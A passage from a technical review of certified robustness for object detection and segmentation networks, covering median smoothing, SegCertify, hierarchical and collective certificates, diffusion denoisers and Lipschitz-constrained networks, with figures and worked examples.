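Certified AP is a harsh summary because losses in precision and recall compound. Chiang and colleagues measured certified precision and recall at five score thresholds and added up the area under the resulting steps. At the strictest threshold, 0.8, the best YOLOv3 version had a certified recall of 11.4% and a certified precision of 29.7%. These multiply to 3.4%, and the lower thresholds add only 0.8 points. Five steps also underestimate the area under the full curve. The 32% AP with no attacker comes from the same five steps, so if the original detector's 48.7% comes from a full curve, part of the drop is due to the way AP was measured.

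Certified recall matters more to a user who is mainly worried about missing objects. At the loosest threshold, 0.1, the smoothed detector finds 38 of every 100 real objects, and 15 of them have a certificate. Ordering boxes by score instead of position raises the certified number to 16.

The table below shows how the guarantee changes with the budget, using the first 500 images and a threshold of 0.8. With no attacker, precision was 89.3% and recall 16.1%.

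| Budget | Percentiles that bound the median | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34th and 66th | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 16th and 84th | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 7.5th and 92.5th | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3rd and 97.7th | 15.8% | 6.8% |

Precision falls much faster than recall as the percentiles move outwards, because an attack might fill more of the slots that are usually empty, and each of these counts as a possible false box.

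### A loose bound or a weak attack?

Chiang and colleagues also attacked their best smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an established attack on detectors, using 20 gradient steps and five noisy copies to estimate each gradient. Recall fell by only 1.1%, whereas the certificate at the strictest threshold does not rule out losing about 45% of the objects that the smoothed detector finds. The paper concludes that the bound is probably quite loose.

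The certificate probably understates the detector's robustness. The lemma assumes the worst possible detector separately for each coordinate, and the worst-case IoU then assumes that one change can push all four sides to their limits. The allowance for sampling error raises the required agreement from 92.5% to 95%. A truck in a misaligned slot also loses its certificate even if no attack could change its detection.

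But the attack was also weak. Five copies are a very rough guide to how the median of 2,000 will move. One NeurIPS reviewer of Chiang and colleagues had asked for an attack tailored to the defence, and sampling noise inside DAG goes only a small way towards that, because DAG doesn't exploit the slots. An attacker who knew how the method orders boxes could try to create one faint extra box at the start of a group, which would push every later vehicle into the wrong slot. This could be much easier than hiding the vehicles, because the detector would have to report the extra box in only about half of the noisy copies of the attacked image to displace the medians.

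The true figure lies between roughly 1% and 45% of detected objects, and narrowing that range would take a better attack or a tighter proof. The attack is so weak that the 1.1% shouldn't count as evidence that the detector is robust.

### What 99.999% confidence covers

The true 92.5th percentile is unknown, so the method replaces it with a value from the sorted sample that is high enough to be safe. The number of samples that fall below the true percentile follows a binomial distribution, whatever the detector does. The $q$-th smallest of $n$ samples is therefore at least as large as the true percentile with probability at least

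$$\sum_{i=0}^{q-1} \binom{n}{i}\, \overline{p}^{\,i}\, (1-\overline{p})^{n-i}$$

Chiang and colleagues require 99.999% confidence for each bound. With 2,000 samples, the upper bound is the 1,899th smallest value and the lower bound is the 102nd. An object must therefore appear in at least 1,899 of the samples.

Certified precision needs many more bounds than the 100 that cover ten detected boxes, because an attacker could also fill slots that are now empty. Nine grid cells and COCO's 80 classes make 720 groups. With only one slot per group and ten bounds per slot, there are 7,200 bounds. A union bound, which adds up their individual error probabilities, limits the chance that any of them is wrong to 7.2% per image.

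The real figure is probably far lower, because a bound on an empty slot can be wrong only if boxes appear there in more than 7.5% of copies, and most slots are far below that. But a claim about a whole image should rest on the proven limit, which is easy to improve. To bring the total failure probability for 7,200 bounds down to 0.1%, each bound needs a failure probability of about one in seven million. An object must then appear in 1,908 copies instead of 1,899.

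A second source of error is that the lemma limits the exact median under attack, but a deployed detector reports the median of a finite sample. Chiang and colleagues' procedure allows for sampling error on the clean image but not on the attacked one. In the worst case, when the true median is right at its limit, the sampled median would fall outside the bound about half the time. A simple fix is to certify the 45th and 55th percentiles as well as the median, since the median of 2,000 samples falls outside the range between the true 45th and 55th percentiles only about once in 100,000 times. This raises the required agreement from 92.5% to 94.1%, before allowing for sampling error on the clean image.

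### The cost per frame

Smoothing with 2,000 copies requires 2,000 detector runs per image, plus the denoiser. If a detector takes 5 milliseconds per run, one frame takes 10 seconds, not counting the denoiser. Keeping up with 30 frames per second would require 60,000 runs per second, or 300 processors running at that speed for one video stream.

Using fewer copies increases the sampling allowance. The figures below are for a budget of 0.36, $\sigma = 0.25$ and 99.999% confidence per bound.

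| Copies per frame | Share of copies that must contain the object |
|---|---|
| 148 | 100% |
| 500 | 97.2% |
| 2,000 | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 93.6% |
| 100,000 | 92.9% |

With fewer than 148 copies, no certificate is possible even if every copy agrees. Using more than 2,000 gains little, so a user with limited computing power is probably better off using it for a better denoiser.

Certifying recorded images offline is much more practical. At 5 milliseconds per run, the 10 million runs for a 5,000-image test set take about 14 hours on one processor. But this only measures how often the smoothed detector can be certified. To benefit from smoothing in the field, the operator must still run the smoothed detector on live video, with enough noisy copies of each frame for a stable median.

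For classifiers, *RRISE* (2026) reduces this computation by training a second network to predict the certified radius. This replaces thousands of noisy runs with one and closely matches the certified accuracy of full sampling. It works best when many inputs share one base model and noise level, as they do in video. It is less clear what the prediction guarantees for a single frame. The 99.999% comes from counting samples drawn for that frame, so a guarantee without them would need a separate proven limit on the second network's error.

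### Later work

Smoothing-based certification has changed little for detectors since 2020. In their 2026 review of certified detection, Lébé and colleagues list median smoothing as the only smoothing method, and consider it hard to deploy where response time is critical because it needs 2,000 runs. Most progress has been on the method's components or on other tasks.

Denoisers have improved the most. A diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, can replace DnCNN in step 2. Tavassolipour and Vahabie (2025) report in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that researchers can use a denoiser to smooth pretrained classifiers without a significant loss of performance. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) extended the approach to segmentation. Even DnCNN raised YOLOv3's certified AP almost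 tenfold, so a diffusion model is an obvious thing to try on detectors.

Results on other tasks suggest some caution. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) put a diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. On clean images at a high noise setting, mean IoU for segmentation fell from 79% to 61% with the smallest version of the model, and classification accuracy fell from 95% to 81%. In one image the denoiser removed a boat, leaving an empty segmentation map. The high setting corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 1.0, four times what Chiang and colleagues used, so the damage at 0.25 should be smaller. A much lower noise setting preserved performance, but adapted attacks succeeded. The missing boat still suggests a risk for small or distant vehicles, which have few pixels for a denoiser to work from.

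For outputs that aren't single labels, *Center Smoothing* (2021) instead finds the smallest ball, under some distance between outputs, that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, and returns its centre. Suppose a ball of radius $R$ around the clean centre still contains more than half of the outputs after any permitted change to the image. The attacked image's smallest ball can then be no larger, and the two balls must overlap, since each contains at least half of the outputs and one contains more than half. So the centre can't move by more than $2R$. For a single box with distance $1 - \text{IoU}$, an $R$ of 0.2 would guarantee an IoU of at least 0.6 with the clean output.

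This removes the need to bound each coordinate separately, but it requires choosing a distance between whole lists of boxes, which gives one number for the whole image. A small distance might mean that ten boxes each moved slightly or that one truck vanished.

Median smoothing has done better on simpler outputs. *Stochastic BIQA* (Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues, 2025) uses it to certify networks that score image quality. Such a network returns one number per image, so there are no detections to align or lose.

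In the most recent direct test on a modern detector, Liu and colleagues compared median smoothing with their own method on YOLO11x and 50 COCO images. They measured the average gap between each method's lower bound on IoU and the lowest IoU that an attack achieved. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the gap was 0.44 for median smoothing and 0.42 for their method at the smaller of two noise levels, and 0.59 and 0.54 at the larger. Median smoothing's bounds were only slightly looser, but the noise was about 100 to 200 times weaker than in the 2020 experiments, and Liu and colleagues' method guarantees only that most random changes are harmless.

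They also estimate that smoothing would need about 3.9 billion samples to certify a radius of 2/255 with a $\sigma$ of 1/765. The number is this large mainly because the noise is so small. The radius is six times $\sigma$, so the relevant percentiles lie about one billionth from the ends of the distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the same l2 radius would need only the 49th and 51st percentiles. The noise has to be about as large as the radius, so smoothing a detector against larger changes always means making it work on noisier images.

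## Certifying a segmentation map by smoothing

Smoothing suits a segmentation map better than a list of boxes, because each pixel can have its own majority vote and predictions don't have to be matched across noisy copies of the image. The difficulty is the number of labels to certify at once, which is 2,097,152 for a 1,024 by 2,048 image from Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes.

### Why separate certificates fail

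The classifier theorem can be applied to segmentation in two direct ways, and Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, explain why both fail. One treats the whole map as a single label. Even if each pixel changed independently in only one noisy copy in a million, the full map would stay unchanged in just 12% of copies, so no map would win a majority.

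The other approach certifies each pixel separately and uses the smallest radius for the whole map. A pixel on the edge between a truck and the road may be classified as "truck" in half of the noisy copies and "road" in the other half. That pixel then has no certificate, so the map has none either, even if the other two million pixels are stable.

Errors also add up across pixels. If each pixel's certificate has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, an image can contain about 2,100 wrong certificates on average. Keeping the chance of any error in the image below 0.001 means allowing each certificate only about a one in two billion chance of being wrong.

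In a simulation with 100 outputs, Fischer and colleagues made one output five times as error-prone as the rest. Treating all the outputs as a single label failed almost as soon as errors appeared. Certifying each output separately failed once the error-prone output became too unstable to certify. Their method, SegCertify, abstained on unstable outputs and, with 1,000 samples, certified nearly all the others.

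### SegCertify, step by step

SegCertify fixes a threshold $\tau$ between 0.5 and 1 in advance. It labels a pixel only if the noisy copies give one label with probability above $\tau$, and otherwise abstains, leaving the pixel blank. Every labelled pixel then shares one radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, a $\tau$ of 0.75 gives a radius of 0.17 and a $\tau$ of 0.95 gives 0.41. The procedure is:

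1. Run the network on 10 noisy copies and take the most common label at each pixel as a guess.
2. Run it on $n$ fresh copies and count how often each guess recurs. Reusing the first 10 copies would bias the count in favour of the guess.
3. For each pixel, compute a p-value, which is the chance of a count at least this high if the label's true probability were only $\tau$.
4. Use the Holm correction to decide which p-values are small enough.
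5. Blank every pixel that fails, and return the other labels with the radius $R$.

One run of the network labels every pixel, so all two million tests share the same copies.

Bonferroni's correction, the simplest for multiple tests, compares every p-value with $\alpha/N$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted failure probability for the image and $N$ is the number of pixels. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/N$, the next with $\alpha/(N-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both keep the probability of any false certificate in the image at most $\alpha$. Neither assumes that pixels are independent, which matters because neighbouring pixels tend to be misclassified together.

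The shared radius loses some information, since a pixel whose label holds in 99.99% of copies gets the same 0.17 as one that barely passes. In return, the procedure only has to test whether each pixel passes, which takes very few samples for stable pixels.

The proof by Fischer and colleagues shows that an attack within the radius $R$ cannot replace a pixel's label with a different one, but the attack may still leave the pixel blank. They state the theorem as if the pixel's output could not change at all. A change of size $R$ can lower a label's probability from $\tau$ to just above one half, which keeps it the most common label but may put it below the threshold for labelling the pixel. At $\tau = 0.75$, the label would need a probability of about 0.91 on the clean image to guarantee that the pixel also stays labelled.

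The guarantee is also useful for live video, because if someone has already altered a frame by less than $R$, any label that SegCertify returns for it is the majority label of the unaltered frame. The 0.001 chance of a false certificate applies to each frame, so at 30 frames a second up to 108 frames an hour could contain one.

### How many copies two million pixels need

The easiest pixel to certify is one on which every copy agrees. If its label's true probability were only $\tau$, all $n$ copies would agree with probability $\tau^n$. To pass the first step of Holm's test, that value must satisfy

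$$\tau^n \le \frac{0.001}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-10}$$

At $\tau = 0.75$ this takes 75 copies, and at $\tau = 0.95$ it takes 419. With fewer, SegCertify abstains on every pixel. This explains why Fischer and colleagues used 100 copies for the lower threshold and 500 for the higher one. It also explains why, with 300 copies, their accuracy fell slowly as they raised $\tau$ to 0.92, then collapsed. By the formula, SegCertify can't certify anything with 300 copies above a $\tau$ of about 0.93.

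The number of pixels matters surprisingly little. Doubling it adds only two or three copies at $\tau = 0.75$ and about 14 at 0.95.

Pixels are harder to certify when some copies disagree. Under Bonferroni's correction, a pixel needs 98 of 100 copies to pass at $\tau = 0.75$, and 499 of 500 at $\tau = 0.95$. A pixel whose label has a true probability of 99% would pass at $\tau = 0.95$ only 4% of the time, though it is well above the threshold. Holm's correction relaxes the requirement to 97 of 100 once about 77% of the image has passed. Switching to it changed abstentions by 0.3 percentage points or less in most of the Cityscapes tests, and by 1.7 points in one setting. Holm's correction takes about 0.1 seconds, so there is little reason not to use it.

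Fischer and colleagues also consider permitting a few errors. At $\tau = 0.95$, a certificate that tolerates up to 999 false pixels, 0.05% of the image, would need 284 unanimous copies instead of 419. But neighbouring pixels go wrong together, so the errors could all fall on one target, and a vehicle of 30 by 30 pixels covers only 900.

### Results on streets, photographs and point clouds

The main tests ran HRNet, a widely used segmentation network, on 100 images from each of two benchmarks. One of them, Pascal Context, contains everyday photographs, resized to 480 by 480 pixels, with 59 classes. The certified results below are for a radius of 0.17, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 100 copies.

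| | Cityscapes accuracy | Mean IoU | Blank | Time per image | Pascal accuracy | Mean IoU | Blank | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 97% | 0.81 | 0% | 0.5 s | 77% | 0.42 | 0% | 0.2 s |
| Trained on noisy images | 91% | 0.57 | 0% | 0.5 s | 53% | 0.18 | 0% | 0.2 s |
| Certified with SegCertify | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 s | 55% | 0.22 | 22% | 19 s |

Most of the drop in performance comes from training the network to cope with noise. Certification itself causes little further drop, and mean IoU even rises slightly, because many of the pixels it leaves blank are ones the network would have labelled wrongly.

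Computing p-values with unoptimised code took about 30 of the 93 seconds, and running the network on a graphics card from 2018 took nearly all the rest. The 110 runs per image are far fewer than the 2,000 that median smoothing needs for boxes, but video at 30 frames a second would still require 3,300 runs a second. Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by using networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity.

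The radius is also very small for an image of this size. A change of 0.17 spread evenly over its 6.3 million colour values alters each by about a sixtieth of a grey level. Still, in an example that Fischer and colleagues picked by hand, an attack of size 0.16 made the undefended network's map very different from the true one.

Raising either the noise level $\sigma$ or the threshold $\tau$ gives a larger certified radius, but raising $\sigma$ lowers accuracy much more. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.5 gives a radius of 0.34, but accuracy on full-size Cityscapes images falls to 34%. Keeping $\sigma$ at 0.25 and raising $\tau$ to 0.90 gives almost the same radius, 0.32, with 86% accuracy and 14% of pixels left blank, though it needs 300 noisy copies and 205 seconds. The stricter threshold loses few pixels because most get the same label in nearly every copy, whereas stronger noise degrades the predictions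 for all of them.

Shrinking the image before segmenting it also helps, because this averages out some of the noise. At half size and $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy recovers from 34% to 86%. But shrinking also loses detail, which pixel accuracy doesn't show. With no noise, the undefended network's mean IoU falls from 0.81 at full size to 0.60 at quarter size, where a vehicle 20 pixels wide becomes 5 pixels wide.

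SegCertify also works on point clouds, the sets of 3D points that a laser scanner produces. Fischer and colleagues tested it on ShapeNet, a collection of 3D object models, where the network assigns each of 2,048 points to a part of the object. An undefended network labelled 90% of points correctly. The certified version labelled 62% correctly and left 32% blank, using 1,000 copies and 54 seconds per object. When the network also received the direction of the surface at each point, the certified version labelled 78% correctly. That result assumes an attacker can't change the surface directions, which is false if the system computes them from the points, so 62% is the safer figure.

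The radius is easier to picture here than for images. ShapeNet objects are scaled so that the furthest point is at distance 1 from the centre. For a vehicle whose furthest point is 3.5 metres from its centre, a radius of 0.17 allows an attacker to move one point by 59 centimetres, or every point by 1.3 centimetres.

### Where the blank pixels fall

Abstentions concentrate where two classes meet, because the predicted edge moves slightly from one noisy copy of the image to the next. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) ran SegCertify on 100 Cityscapes images, and it abstained on 19.3% of boundary pixels and 5.1% of other pixels. On ACDC, a set of street scenes in adverse conditions, the figures were 35.0% and 20.2%.

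An image-wide abstention rate is therefore a poor measure of abstention on small objects, whose pixels mostly lie near an edge. Suppose the smoothed model abstains on every pixel within two pixels of a vehicle's outline. A vehicle of 100 by 100 pixels then keeps labels on 92% of its pixels, one of 20 by 20 on 64%, and one of 10 by 10 on 36%. Losing the smallest of these vehicles completely would lower the pixel accuracy of a Cityscapes image by 0.005 percentage points.

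Chest X-rays show the same effect. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their areas. As the radius rose from 0.17 to 0.67, the certified score fell only from 0.95 to 0.90 for lungs, but from 0.78 to 0.28 for clavicles, the smallest structures in the test. Even then, only 12% of the pixels in the whole image were blank.

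Blank pixels also make the reported mean IoU optimistic. Fischer and colleagues leave them out of the predicted region, so a blank vehicle pixel counts as missed, but a blank road pixel beside the vehicle does not lower the vehicle's IoU. That road pixel has no certificate, so an attack might change its label to "vehicle". A strict lower bound on IoU has to assume that every blank pixel takes the worst possible label. For the 20 by 20 vehicle, this lowers the IoU from 0.64 to 0.44, because the 176 blank pixels outside the outline count as false vehicle pixels. For the 100 by 100 vehicle, it falls only from 0.92 to 0.85. The certified mean IoU of 0.59 on Cityscapes is therefore not a guaranteed minimum under attack, although the individual pixel labels used to compute it are certified.

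### Coarser labels instead of blanks

A pixel often gets no certified label because the network splits its predictions between two similar classes. If it labels a pixel "truck" in 60% of the noisy copies and "car" in 38%, neither label reaches a threshold of 75%, but "vehicle" holds in 98%. Anani and colleagues' method, AdaptiveCertify, certifies the broader label in such cases.

The method needs a hierarchy of classes in which, for example, "bus" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle". It uses a first batch of noisy copies to estimate how close the top two classes are at each pixel, and the closer they are, the broader the label it tries. It then runs the SegCertify test on fresh copies, so choosing the label doesn't bias the test. The certified radius stays the same.

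At a radius of 0.17, this reduced the share of blank pixels on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, all pixels | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| Cityscapes, boundary pixels | 19.3% | 13.7% |
| ACDC | 21.8% | 16.4% |
| Pascal Context | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| COCO-Stuff (171 classes) | 21.7% | 14.2% |

Anani and colleagues give broad labels only partial credit, because full credit would reward a method for calling everything "object". With 19 classes, a correct label that covers four scores $1 - \log 4/\log 19 = 0.53$. The gains on this scale are small, from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff.

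The method can't help with a pixel whose predicted label switches between "vehicle" and "road" if the only category covering both is as broad as "everything". This is usually the case at the outline of a vehicle, which may be why most blank boundary pixels remain. The hierarchy also needs to be chosen with care, because grouping a bus with an armoured carrier would reduce abstentions but certify a label that no longer separates civilians from targets.

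### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Another way to reduce abstentions is to clean each noisy copy before the network segments it. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* does this with a publicly available denoiser, then applies the SegCertify tests unchanged. The benefit is clearest for networks not trained on noise, such as a purchased model that the user can't retrain. On half-size Cityscapes images with $\sigma = 0.25$, an ordinary HRNet reached a certified accuracy of 48% without the denoiser and 74% with it.

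The paper also reports a mean gain of 21 points in accuracy over earlier methods on the two benchmarks, but that figure depends heavily on the comparison. The best diffusion results used a newer and larger segmentation network, and the SegCertify baseline was the full-size version, whose accuracy collapses under strong noise. Fischer and colleagues report much better results at smaller image sizes, on 100 images chosen in the same way. All the Cityscapes results below use 100 copies and $\tau = 0.75$.

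| Method | Accuracy at radius 0.17 | Mean IoU | Accuracy at radius 0.34 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, full size | 88% | 0.59 | 34% | 0.06 |
| SegCertify, half size | 88% | 0.54 | 86% | 0.54 |
| Diffusion with the newer network, full size | 77% | 0.41 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Diffusion with ordinary HRNet, quarter size | 78% | 0.41 | 68% | 0.29 |

Shrinking the image and training on noise beats the diffusion model at both radii on Cityscapes. The diffusion model is clearly better on Pascal Context, where it reached 54% accuracy at radius 0.34 with the newer network, compared with 36% for half-size SegCertify. Part of this gap is due to the better network.

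Image size probably explains the difference. The denoiser accepts only 256-by-256-pixel images, so the pipeline shrinks each Cityscapes frame to a quarter of its height and an eighth of its width, then enlarges the result. A 20-by-20-pixel vehicle shrinks to about 5 by 2.5 pixels. Pascal images shrink much less. A denoiser that works at full resolution might reverse the Cityscapes result, but it would also be slower. Even the 256-pixel denoiser raised the time per image from 93 to 131 seconds.

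Denoising in one step worked better than denoising in the many small steps that diffusion models use to generate pictures. With the newer network at radius 0.34 on Cityscapes, accuracy was 65% with one step and 52% with many. In one photograph, repeated denoising removed a flower pot and a person reading.

### Making the attacker split the budget

SegCertify assumes an attacker can use the full perturbation budget against every pixel at once, but a change that hides a truck on the left may have little effect on the labels of a truck on the right. A collective certificate accounts for this when bounding how many labels a single change can alter.

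The gain depends on the network labelling each pixel mainly from its surroundings. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, build this into the noise. They divide the image into a grid, and to label one cell they add weak noise near that cell and stronger noise far away. If the noise at input value $d$ has standard deviation $\sigma_d$, a label with probability $q$ survives every change $\delta$ that satisfies

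$$\sum_d \frac{\delta_d^2}{\sigma_d^2} < \left(\Phi^{-1}(q)\right)^2$$

Changes far from the cell have little effect because the noise there is strong. An optimisation program then finds the division of the budget that breaks the most labels. Schuchardt and colleagues group pixels and relax the program to make it solvable without invalidating the guarantee.

Suppose two trucks stand at opposite ends of an image. Each truck's labels are computed with noise of 0.15 near that truck and 1.0 elsewhere, and they hold in 95% of noisy copies. Changing one truck's labels takes a perturbation of size 0.25, and changing both trucks' labels takes 0.35. An attacker with a budget of 0.30 can therefore change either truck's labels but not both, though certifying each truck separately would count both as lost. With 15 trucks, each in its own region, changing all their labels would take 0.83.

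On photographs from the older Pascal VOC benchmark, separate certificates with this noise certified nothing beyond a radius of 0.45. The collective certificate extended the limit to 1.15. However, each grid cell needs its own noisy copies. A 3 by 5 grid with 10,240 copies per cell requires 153,600 runs per image, or about 13 minutes at 5 milliseconds per run. When Schuchardt and colleagues gave SegCertify the same number of runs, it matched or beat localized smoothing over most of the settings, so the need for extra sampling mostly cancels the gain.

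The gain remains if the network labels each tile of the image from that tile alone. One set of noisy copies then serves every tile. With a network restricted to a 2 by 2 grid, Schuchardt and colleagues obtained better certificates than SegCertify at the same mean IoU. The restriction itself lowers accuracy, because the network sees only a quarter of the scene when it labels each tile.

A collective certificate also guarantees that a minimum number of labels will not change, but does not identify which ones. It might prove that at least eight of ten vehicles in a spread-out convoy keep their labels. It adds little for a vehicle that an attacker has singled out, because the attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation budget there.

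### Conformal reachability and random changes

Much more impressive numbers come from a method with a weaker guarantee. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, analyse the original network without smoothing it. They sample random changes from the permitted set, run the network on each altered image, and record the score of every class at every pixel. They use a first batch of these images to estimate the range over which each score usually varies. They then use a second batch to choose a single scale factor for all the ranges, large enough that almost every image in that batch has all its scores within them.

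The method counts a pixel as robust if the lowest score in the range for its label is above the highest score of every other class. It takes the scale factor from the largest deviation across all the scores in the image, so it doesn't need to correct for two million separate tests. On Cityscapes, with 921 images in the second batch, it guarantees with 99.7% confidence that the robust pixels all keep their labels under at least 99% of random changes.

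Hashemi and colleagues compare the share of pixels that each method fails to certify, using the same type of network and the same radii.

| Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Conformal reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

The last column barely changes as the radius grows almost fivefold, which suggests that the random changes hardly affect the network. Because images have so many dimensions, a random change of l2 size 0.82 typically moves the image only 0.0003 towards the nearest image with a different label, whereas an attacker can move it the full 0.82. The guarantee also leaves out up to 1% of random changes, and an attacker can pick from those.

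Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes uniformly distributed changes and therefore differs from SegCertify's. The table's columns thus measure different properties, even though the paper calls its altered images adversarial.

The method does have an advantage for disturbances that no attacker chooses. Its guarantee applies to the network the user will deploy, which runs at normal speed once the analysis is done, and the analysis can use whatever distribution best describes the real disturbance. One test darkens randomly chosen bright pixels. The analysis took about 18 minutes per 720 by 960 video frame, with 8,000 images in the second batch and a guarantee covering 99.9% of random changes. Hashemi and colleagues suggest a version that allows for the worst distribution near the assumed one, but leave it to future work.

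## Using networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it needs many runs per image to measure how stable the output is. A network built with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one run per image for a certificate, which has no sampling error.

### Building the limit into each layer

A network is a chain of layers, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. Ordinary training does not limit this value. If each of 50 layers can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 640 million. The network's true constant may be far smaller, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that the product is typically much too pessimistic an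 estimate and gives very small certificates.

The usual solution is to give every layer a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value achieves this, but it leaves the other singular values below 1. If 50 layers each shrink a difference between two inputs to 0.9 of its length, only 0.5% of that difference remains. The network then has trouble separating its scores for different classes, and the certificate depends on that separation.

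Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so all their singular values are 1. An ordinary training step would break this property, so Lébé and colleagues restore it by repeatedly replacing a matrix $M$ with $\frac{3}{2}M - \frac{1}{2}MM^\top M$, which pushes every singular value towards 1. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one round and 0.995 after two.

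The activation functions between these layers matter too. The common ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which never magnifies a difference but can erase one. For example, the pairs (−1, 3) and (−5, 3) are 4 apart, and ReLU turns both into (0, 3). GroupSort instead sorts the numbers within small groups in descending order, so the pairs become (3, −1) and (3, −5), which are still 4 apart.

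These constraints lengthen training but don't slow the finished network, because designers can store the final matrices as ordinary weights. Massena and colleagues measured a training slowdown of 2.4 times with batches of 30 images but only 9% with batches of 100.

The approach rules out some popular architectures. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by itself. Replacements exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

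The constraints also reduce accuracy. The largest model trained in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has two billion parameters. It classified 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly, and 41.2% were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.14. The smoothed classifier from 2019 reached 49% certified accuracy at a larger radius of 0.5, but it needed 100,000 samples per image.

### From a score gap to a radius

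A segmentation network gives each pixel one score per class and picks the highest. To change the label, an attacker must close the gap between the top two scores. The cheapest way is to lower the top score by half the gap and raise the second by the other half, which is an l2 change of the gap divided by $\sqrt{2}$. In a network with Lipschitz constant $L$, an image change of size $\|\delta\|$ can alter the scores by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The label therefore holds for every image change smaller than

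$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the top two scores. With $L = 1$ and a gap of 0.40, the radius is 0.28. A large gap is worthless without a small $L$. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary classifier had a gap of 10.2 but lost it within a distance of about 0.07, while a constrained classifier had a certified radius of 0.24.

The gap determines the radius, so training has to enlarge the gap. When Massena and colleagues trained a constrained network purely for accuracy, it labelled 92.1% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, compared with 94.4% for the same architecture without constraints. The difference in mean IoU was larger, at 0.52 compared with 0.65. The constrained network's gaps were also so small that it certified almost nothing at useful radii. Massena and colleagues therefore trained the networks they went on to certify with a setting that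 gives up more accuracy for larger gaps.

### Spending the budget on the weakest pixels

Massena and colleagues make the attacker split the budget between pixels by applying the Lipschitz limit to the scores of all pixels together. Each pixel has its own scores, so changing two labels takes two separate score changes, and the size of the combined change is the square root of the sum of their squares. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can therefore change $n$ labels only if

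$$R_1^2 + R_2^2 + \dots + R_n^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

An attacker who wants to change as many labels as possible starts with the pixels that have the smallest radii. This is the simplest kind of knapsack problem, since every pixel counts equally and only the perturbation needed to change each label differs. Sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squared radii solves it exactly.

Suppose an image has five correctly labelled pixels, $L$ is 1 and the budget is 0.17, which is 0.0289 when squared.

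| Pixel | Gap between top two scores | Radius | Squared radius | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.057 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.099 | 0.0098 | 0.0130 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.141 | 0.0200 | 0.0330 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.156 | 0.0242 | 0.0572 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.283 | 0.0800 | 0.1372 |

The attacker can make A and B wrong but not C as well, so at least three of the five pixels (60%) stay correct. Separate certificates would guarantee only pixel E, or 20%, because the other four radii are all below 0.17. The same table also gives a lower bound on the budget needed to make a given number of pixels wrong, such as $\sqrt{0.0330} = 0.18$ for three pixels. A pixel that was already wrong has a radius of zero, so it uses none of the attacker's budget.

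Like other collective certificates, this one doesn't identify which pixels stay correct. The attacker could choose C alone and leave A and B untouched.

### Speed against accuracy on Cityscapes

Massena and colleagues compared this bound with SegCertify, the smoothing method that leaves unstable pixels blank, on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Both methods used DeepLabV3. The network was constrained for the Lipschitz bound and trained on noisy images for SegCertify. Blank pixels counted as wrong.

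| Budget | Method | Runs per image | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 60 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63 s |

To certify a radius of 0.17 with 60 copies, SegCertify needs a noise level above about 0.31, which ruins the predictions. With 120 copies, it can use a noise level of 0.2.

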